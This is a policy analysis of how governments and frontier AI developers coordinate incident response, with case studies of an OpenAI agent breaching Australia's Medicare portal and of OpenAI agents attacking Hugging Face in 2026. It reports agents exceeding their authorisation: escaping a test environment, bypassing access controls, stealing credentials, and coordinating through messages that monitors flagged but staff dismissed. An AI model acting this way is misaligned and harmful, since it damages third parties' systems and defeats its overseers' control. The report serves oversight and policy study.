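# How governments without model expertise coordinate incident response with frontier AI developers

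## What the developer holds and what the state holds

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also run their models as agents, which use digital tools and work through long tasks with little human help. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on its developer, causes or nearly causes harm that needs a response. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

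Several incidents became public in the summer of 2026. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the British Parliament by the minister for AI, described agents that had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. It mentioned reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. All three had been running the agents themselves.

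When something goes wrong at a frontier developer, the company usually has the logs, the model and the people who understand it, while the government has legal authority, intelligence and contact with those harmed. The government often has to begin by asking the company what happened.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents. It invited developers, security firms and researchers to help it prepare guidance, as the White House's AI Action Plan had directed. One speaker was the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He presented a set of definitions, which the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out at more length. The definitions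 are the Forum's, not an official NIST standard.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and does not need an event to trigger it. It depends on trust, because a company that expects a fine or a lawsuit will say less. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. It usually runs one way, from company to regulator, within a fixed time and under a legal duty. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

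According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer's technical, legal and security teams mainly lead the response, and government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. An agency may receive a complete report but have nobody who can use it.

The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and some of its advice suits them, such as narrow definitions and deadlines that leave time for analysis. Its preference for voluntary channels for near misses is open to dispute. A near miss leaves no victim to complain, so a government relying on those channels may learn of one only if the developer chooses to mention it. The British government has left the question open. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) promised work on how to identify and report near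 misses.

A second distinction from the workshop is between attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data, and harm that results from the misuse or malfunction of AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026) drew this distinction in *AI Incident Management*, speaking for NIST and its AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For attacks they borrowed a definition from cybersecurity: an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

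That definition suits theft, but it is a poor fit for an agent that does damage while working for its own operator, because the agent may have had permission to be on the system where it started. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the comments (2026). American agencies have since written a separate definition for such "control incidents".

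### The tasks of a response

Security teams already have a standard sequence for responding to an incident. In workshop abstracts from NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services described NIST's four-phase cycle, which starts with preparation and moves through detection and analysis to containment and recovery. He added that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their plans for it. When a company and a government have to respond together, it helps to divide the sequence into smaller tasks, because the company has the means to do some of them and the government has the means to do others.

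**Detect.** The developer can watch its own systems. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) summarises a scheme from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in which the developer decides beforehand which signals should trigger a response, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse. The state's intelligence services may know of a hostile group's plans, and victims call the police or a cybersecurity agency. Sometimes the state is itself the victim, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

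Notification is the developer's first report of an incident to a public authority. If the incident happened inside the company's own test environment, the developer may be the only one able to report it. The state designates where reports go, sets a deadline (as California, New York and the European Union have done by law) and decides how it may use the information. A limited-use protection restricts that use, so the company has less reason to delay reporting while it consults its lawyers.

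Assessing an incident means establishing how serious it is and what the model can do. This requires the full record of the agent's steps as well as the outcome. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) gives an example from Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. Assessment also takes computing power. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive. The state can add secret intelligence about adversaries and knowledge of which public systems must not fail, both of which the developer lacks.

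**Containment** means stopping an incident from spreading. The developer has nearly all the direct means of doing this at the source. A government may have the legal power to order a halt, but the company's engineers carry it out. When an incident reaches the state's own systems, the state can disconnect them. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Britain's work and pensions ministry took services offline in November 2026 after a cyberattack, and that the Prime Minister said the attackers had used AI. Taking services offline protects the ministry but cuts off the people who depend on them.

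Investigators need logs, the model's weights and the computing environment in which it ran, all of which the developer can overwrite during normal operations. Voluntary US practices issued in October 2026 therefore ask operators to preserve weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The state can compel documents and testimony where it has jurisdiction over the company. An independent organisation with access to the developer's records or staff can add technical skill, though usually on the company's terms. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

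The developer's logs are the best guide to which systems an agent touched, and so to who should be warned. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by agents, according to *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026). A public agency is better placed to find the right person at a hospital or water company, persuade them the call is genuine, and help afterwards. British plans for agent incidents include support for the people affected, according to *Build machines that serve us* (The Tribune).

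During recovery, the developer repairs or retrains the model and tests it again. The October practices ask operators to confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. Meanwhile, the owners of damaged systems, including public bodies, restore their own services.

After an incident, the developer can study its own case in more detail than anyone else, but only a body that receives reports from several companies can see that the same fault has occurred at more than one of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared some information of this kind since March 2025, under a voluntary agreement limited to defined categories of risk. A government can go further by publishing findings and changing the rules.

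### How a developer contains an incident

A model's weights are the numbers produced by its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. As long as the developer keeps the weights to itself, it decides who can use the model and on what terms. Neilon lists the measures this control allows. The developer can block particular users or admit only those on an approved list. It can limit how often users query the model, which slows high-volume misuse and gives the developer more time to respond. It can switch off a capability or prohibit a type of use, such as use in critical infrastructure. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model. Withdrawal also cuts off every law-abiding customer, so the developer needs to plan a backup service in advance.

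An earlier model is one such backup. Reverting to it keeps a service running while engineers repair the newer version, provided the earlier model does not have the same fault.

Halting a run is the equivalent measure for a model still in training or testing, where several of the incidents of 2026 began. The developer can do this without asking anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in the next stage of its latest model's development to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular emergency, but a developer can use the same measure in an emergency. A halt does not undo what an agent has already done on other people's machines. The developer needs the help of the machines' owners to do that, and often needs a public authority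 to reach them.

Most of these measures fail once the weights are public, whether the developer released them or a thief did. Users can then run copies on their own hardware, where the developer has no logs of their requests and cannot block or slow them. Users can also strip out the model's safeguards. The developer can withdraw the model from its own site, but nobody can recall all the copies. Neilon describes the tools as minimal or non-existent in this situation. Hosting companies can still take down the copies on their servers, and the likely targets can repair their defences.

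The leading public models match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute. If that gap holds, a developer that contains a dangerous capability in a closed model gives the rest of the world several months to prepare.

### Three kinds of dependence

A government may depend on a developer to tell it what has happened, to explain it, or to act. Each kind of dependence needs a different remedy, and a government can fix one and still have the others.

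A state that does not know about an incident needs to be notified or to have its own source of information. In the autumn of 2026, Britain had no general requirement for developers to notify the state. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, the likely victims, as ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Under such a duty, the state would learn about attacks that reached a hospital but not about an agent that a developer stopped in time.

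A state that receives a full incident report may still not understand it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) told the NIST workshop that an AI system's behaviour is closely tied to its data, its components and the setting in which it runs, and that observers find it hard to infer causes from what they can see. To interpret a report, a state needs skilled staff, computing power and model access, which means the ability to query, test or inspect a model and its records. Model access ranges from the public version that anyone can use to internal logs and weights. Even then, a government may be relying on a developer whose own understanding is limited. AISI told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

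The state's inability to act is partly legal and partly technical. A court order may not reach a company abroad, and it is of little use once a model's weights are public. Enforcement is another, older problem. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, and that it began with four people for thousands of mills.

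An agency that can order a model's withdrawal but cannot judge the incident may shut down a service that hospitals rely on, or cause the company to erase the evidence. A reporting law or a power to issue orders therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved on its own.

### How governments differ

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest public testing body, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

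Britain lacks firm control over the companies, so AISI could keep its staff and computers and still lose access to the most important models. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American parent, and AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, after talks with the US government and the developers. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked whether this would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has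 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American position is nearly the reverse. Most leading Western developers are American companies subject to American law, but the federal testing centre, CAISI, is small. CAISI made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These agreements let the government evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can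 take place in classified settings.

The centre has few people to make use of such deep access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said at the time that CAISI did not have the companies' staff or computing power for rigorous testing (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but by November it still had no permanent director. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which offers guidance on evaluation methods rather than findings about a particular model.

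Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor early access to models. Their officials can test the version of a model sold to the public, with its safeguards on, and read what the company and foreign institutes publish. During an incident, they depend on the developer's goodwill or a call from an ally. Britain has offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Accepting would improve a country's understanding, but would also make it dependent on Britain, whose own access depends on the companies and on Washington.

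### A core group and an advisory council

Few governments can hire enough model experts before the next incident, so they have to organise the knowledge that others hold. One arrangement uses two bodies, a core group and an advisory council. The core group consists of the few agencies that take decisions and speak for the state during an incident, and one of them, the lead agency, answers for the whole response. The group is small so that it can act quickly. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies for which governments built their procedures. Keeping the group small also lets Parliament, the courts and the public tell who decided what. The core group will seldom include anyone who knows the model in question or, say, the hospital network it has disrupted, so the advisory council supplies that knowledge. The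 council is a standing body of people from industry, infrastructure, research and civil society, and it has no power to command. Its members can also pass warnings to sectors where agencies have no contacts. The council has to exist beforehand because people who first meet in an emergency lose hours working out whom to trust. Since some council members may work for the company under scrutiny, the core group makes the decisions.

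## The Medicare portal breach in Australia, 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, did not notice the breach and learned of it almost three months later from an email OpenAI sent to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived.

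The breach did little damage as far as is known, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, later called it minor in terms of personal privacy. It is worth studying because so much of the correspondence is public. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on those documents.

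### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had set it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and bypassed its access controls. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions.

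Accounts differ on what else the agent reached. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents, reports that The Guardian counted three systems besides the one at Services Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, gives a total of three government websites.

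| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on record | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily sweep | 84 |
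| 14 September | The team begins to check whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and Services Australia alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, the date in California, but it was already 19 June in Australia. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days because it mixes an American date with an Australian one. The gap was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

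### Where the time went

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the breach. Services Australia could have spotted the intrusion, which took place on its own server, but did not.

OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before the Australian government did. The gap may have been slightly longer, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have found it earlier. HeadTopics reports that Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. Although OpenAI could reach senior ministers, its security team wrote to an address for tip-offs from the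 public.

The government was responsible for the last nine days. The email arrived before dawn on a Thursday and went unread for about 35 and a half hours. On Monday, Services Australia's cybersecurity team began testing whether the flaw existed, and the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an early warning. Analysts in the agency's 24-hour operations centre continued the work overnight. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw, and Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

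The news then took roughly four more days to reach the officials responsible for coordination. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's handling of major cyber incidents, and the supporting National Office of Cyber Security learned of it only nine days after the email. So did Australia's AI Safety Institute, the public body with the most relevant expertise. A minister received a briefing before Albanese did, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC's account.

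OpenAI's wording probably slowed the response. The company described a "security vulnerability" and sent its email to a mailbox for vulnerabilities, and McDonald's early warning also mentioned only "a potential vulnerability". A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, but an agent had already exploited this one, as OpenAI said further down in the same email. Staff who read the email as an ordinary tip-off had good reason to confirm the flaw before telling anyone senior, whereas reading it as a report of a break-in by an AI agent would have given them good reason to call the Signals Directorate that afternoon.

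Thirty-eight days passed between OpenAI recording the breach and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI accounted for 29 of those days and the government for nine. The government's delay did no known harm, but nine days would be far too long in an emergency. According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs, said the usual time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, the email sat unopened for more than three times as long as attackers usually need to exploit a vulnerability.

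The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already publicly reported weaknesses in how Services Australia and AUSTRAC, the financial crime agency, managed cyber incidents. It made 19 recommendations, and Services Australia agreed to ten. The ANAO judged the arrangements at both agencies "partly effective" and thought neither was well placed to keep working or recover after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. It also noted that 82 per cent of the government bodies covered by its figures said they had an incident response plan, though an agency can use such a plan only after someone recognises that an incident has happened.

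A reporting deadline that runs from the developer's discovery would have shortened only the 29 days. To shorten the 54 days, either OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely while they ran, or Services Australia would have had to monitor its server more closely. To shorten the nine days, the Australian government needed a better route from a mailbox to the Coordinator, which it could have built without a new law or help from OpenAI.

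### What Canberra could check for itself

Once it had the email, Services Australia could examine its own server and respond without depending on OpenAI. Its staff confirmed the flaw, repaired it and strengthened the system around it. The agency also took the portal offline and moved the information to a more secure environment, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

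The Australian government depended on OpenAI for almost all its information about the agent. A server's owner can find traces of a visitor, but those traces seldom show whether the visitor was an AI model, what its operator had asked it to do, or whether anyone at the AI company had told it to break in. OpenAI had the record of the agent's steps. It was also the only party that could search its other runs for further visits to Australian systems, so the government had to trust both the search and OpenAI's summary of it.

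In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. It offered to brief the agency's security teams and supply supporting evidence. Albanese later told reporters there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details. Services Australia could support part of that claim itself, because it knew which files the portal held and that none were patient records. The government needed OpenAI's records to establish what the agent had copied and what happened to the copies at the company. In November, Albanese said an investigation was still under way.

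The Australian government had few ways to compel OpenAI to hand over those records. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying the government was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics reported that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article contains the stronger claim that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered that question.

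The domestic security service, ASIO, may have another route. It told a parliamentary committee in November that it can apply for international production orders, which could help it obtain data from AI companies overseas. *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, relays ABC News's report of this evidence. ASIO can apply for these orders on national security grounds, which would be hard to justify for an intrusion that the Prime Minister calls minor.

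OpenAI also had some control over when the public found out. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese announced it first, on 24 September, saying the agent had accessed "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. He had known about the breach for only a few days. If OpenAI had announced it earlier, ministers would have faced questions when their own cyber centre had barely begun to examine it.

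### OpenAI's explanation and apology

OpenAI said that the breach was unintentional and that it learned of it only in August, while checking past runs for misaligned activity (behaviour its developers did not intend). This accounts for the first 54 days of the delay. In its reported statements, the company conceded the later delay but said little about its cause. Albanese spoke to Altman to express Australia's extreme concern, and Altman acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV.

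OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and admitted that it should have responded better. It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the parliamentary inquiry then under way, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Criticism continued after the apology, and on 8 October Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the warning email.

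Kwon appeared before the committee in Sydney in early October, alongside Anthropic. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon apologised to the committee's members and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents. Both companies told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Agreeing in principle committed them to little, since nobody had yet proposed a deadline or a penalty. They also stood to gain, because a law would specify whom to notify and bind their competitors too.

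### The group that reviewed the response

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on the day Albanese went public, named Services Australia, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator as partners. By November the government also listed its Office of AI. The group had to decide whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C wanted recommendations on reporting rules, roles and escalation inside government, AI firms' obligations to the state during an incident, whether the law deters such incidents, and the security of government networks.

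This comes close to a core group. It was small, it had a clear lead agency, and its members could supply intelligence, technical testing, coordination and knowledge of the damaged system. PM&C has no special expertise in AI or computer security, but it answers to the Prime Minister and can settle disputes between departments. But the group was formed two weeks after the email, to study the response. Services Australia was working largely alone in the days when someone needed to take charge.

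Several members were also reviewing their own conduct. Services Australia had left the email unread for a day and a half, and the Signals Directorate had known for about four days before the Coordinator did. This matters more because the government published only the group's 18 recommendations, not its findings. Outsiders cannot see whether the reviewers thought a daily sweep was good enough, or why the alert of 15 September went no further for so long. The public has learned more about those nine days from the papers Senator Payman requested than from the review.

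The published arrangements include no advisory council from outside government. The terms of reference name no company, hospital, university or civil society group, although officials may have consulted some informally. Outsiders took part through parliament, where the committee questioned the developers in public. A parliamentary committee takes evidence over weeks to advise on law, so it could not have told a cybersecurity team on a Friday afternoon that an email about an AI model deserved a phone call. A standing council might have done so if someone had forwarded it the email, but a better rule for handling the mailbox would have been simpler.

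### AI incidents in Australia's crisis plans

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out leaders, coordination arrangements and a national plan for each type of hazard. AI incidents do not fit neatly under any of these types, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. The nearest is the cyber incident, whose definition is close to the one NIST borrowed for attacks on AI systems. The cybersecurity minister leads the response to a cyber incident, and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it.

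In June 2025, the government released a new Australian Cyber Response Plan for cyber incidents serious enough to count as crises under the framework. The plan added a fourth tier of coordination for a "Nationally Catastrophic Incident", one of extreme impact and complexity (The Strategist, *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better*, 2025). The Medicare breach meets the definition of a cyber incident because the agent read files that were not public. But it was far from a national crisis, so a crisis plan would have helped little. The failure occurred at a much lower level, where an agency decides that a message is more than routine and tells the people who coordinate.

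The Open Forum article calls for AI incidents to become a separate hazard category with a dedicated crisis plan. It cites China, whose national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. There is a reasonable case for this, since cyber incident definitions fit badly when an authorised agent does harm, as Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST, and departments could lose time arguing over who leads. The Medicare breach is weak evidence for it, though, because the cyber category fitted and a new label would not have got the email opened sooner. A separate category would also create disputes over which category applies, since many AI incidents will be cyber incidents too.

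The rapid review made a smaller request, asking the agencies responsible for national crisis plans to consider how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover, and to report their findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026. Under its terms of reference, the review was to advise on roles and escalation pathways. Of the reported recommendations, this one comes closest to doing so, but it does not address the problem at Services Australia.

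### What the review recommended

Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", both for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by agents. Depending on the threshold the government sets, this could cover an agent that misbehaved inside a developer's test environment and harmed nobody outside it. The recommendation has no start date, and accepting it would commit the government only to considering mandatory reporting.

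Ministers and journalists made the review sound more definite than it was. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. EconoTimes correctly reported that the review created no new duty. The confusion arose partly because the government separately announced that day that it would legislate to make frontier developers notify it of incidents. Mandatory reporting is therefore government policy but not yet law, and it does not follow from the review's wording.

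Recommendation 4 is for the government to encourage early reporting by exploring protections for developers and others who disclose AI incidents or near misses, similar to Australia's existing limited-use protections. It is hard to know whether such protections would have led OpenAI to report sooner. The company had no duty to report in August and faced no obvious penalty, so fear of a regulator was not the most likely reason for its silence. It may have feared bad publicity, which limited-use rules don't protect against. The protections will matter more once Australia has a regulator that can fine companies.

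By contrast, Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department, with the Federal Police, Home Affairs and others, to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Burke said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors could instead ask what precautions the company had taken.

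Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wanted the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability because he considered the firms too rich for fines to work. But a developer whose managers risk prosecution has a strong reason to send an incident to its lawyers before telling anyone else. A state that learns of incidents mainly from developers could lose its best source of information. The sanction would also be untested at first. Bot Mutiny relayed the Guardian's report that OpenAI would face no criminal penalty over the breach, and that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

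To allow penalties without discouraging candour, the parliamentary committee recommended in its final report of November 2026 that regulators should not be able to base penalties on information that companies must give to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The arrangement is sensible, but it depends on regulators being able to find their own evidence. After the Medicare breach, they would have had little beyond the server at Services Australia. Unless investigators can also demand logs from the developer, the protection could in practice cover most of the evidence.

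The remaining recommendations would build knowledge inside government. Agency staff would receive AI training, departments would raise their baseline defences, and fewer government systems would be reachable from the internet. The AI Safety Institute would consider what capacity it needs to do technical research and evaluate models. The reviewers also urged the government to encourage frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia. Marles called engagement with these companies one of the review's central recommendations.

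The Australian government relies on frontier developers' goodwill to hear about incidents, while also trying to attract these companies, regulate them and bargain with them over copyright. It had refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training their models, and Reuters reported that the breach added to the friction. The committee observed that frontier developers see the current copyright arrangements as a barrier to training in Australia.

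### The planned regulator and the AI standards

The government's second announcement of 10 November described a new frontier AI regulator that would enforce the rules with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Developers that want to operate in Australia would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment. They would also have to manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

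Controls during development are most relevant to the Medicare breach because the agent came from an internal run rather than a product on sale. The Digital Duty of Care, which parliament passed in November and which takes effect in late 2027, obliges online services, including AI chatbots, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. An agent that a company runs for its own research is probably not such a service, so the law might not cover it.

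Much of the planned regime is still undecided. Piper Alderman's list of missing details includes the definition of a frontier AI company, the threshold for a notifiable incident and the meaning of "rapidly". The ministers did not mention limited-use protection in this announcement, even though they had accepted a recommendation to explore it. The proposal also does not specify which office companies should contact. It would have them notify "the Australian Government", as OpenAI did at 2.42 am on 10 September. For the duty to work, the law or the guidance under it will have to name an office that monitors messages overnight and knows which officials to alert.

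The government intends to write these duties into its Australian AI Standards. According to HeadTopics, Albanese said the standards were due by the end of 2026 and would prescribe how companies notify the government of incidents. They were still a proposal at the start of December. Ministers plan to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027, and ASPI, citing ABC News, expected draft laws early that year. Until parliament passes them, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian system can decide whether to tell the government.

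The committee's final report, which makes 46 non-binding recommendations, has more detail on what the state should be able to see. It calls for clear reporting deadlines, more money for the AI Safety Institute, and evaluators who work inside the developers with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Companies that train their models abroad could satisfy the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This option matters most for Australia because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. It would give Canberra a second source of information about an incident, but only while the foreign institutes keep their own access, and Britain's institute found in September that its access was not guaranteed. The committee also recorded evidence that suppliers' decisions and export controls, even those imposed by a close ally, can cut off access to advanced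 models.

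## The Hugging Face attack, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform researchers use to store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and had not told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Companies and private investigators did almost all of the documented work between the attack and these reports.

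### Two halves of the evidence

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents reached the internet from an environment that should have kept them off it, and some guessed that Hugging Face held material that would help with the tasks.

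Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. Another team had seen agents doing the same thing in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize this was significant. All of this comes from OpenAI's own report.

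Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort real signals from noise, caught the intrusion. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and told the public three days later. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the system used.

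The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on the company's own machines. A government's investigators could face the same refusals in an emergency unless they arrange access beforehand or keep a capable model of their own.

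Hugging Face had good evidence of what the attacker did. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Its investigators could follow the attacker from server to server and list the stolen credentials. According to DW, co-founder Clement Delangue said afterwards that the sophistication of the attack had made the company suspect a frontier developer. But outside the company's network, the trail led through other people's machines and accounts. The company's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, but that alone could have meant that someone had hijacked the server, as the agents had hijacked a customer's machine at the cloud provider Modal.

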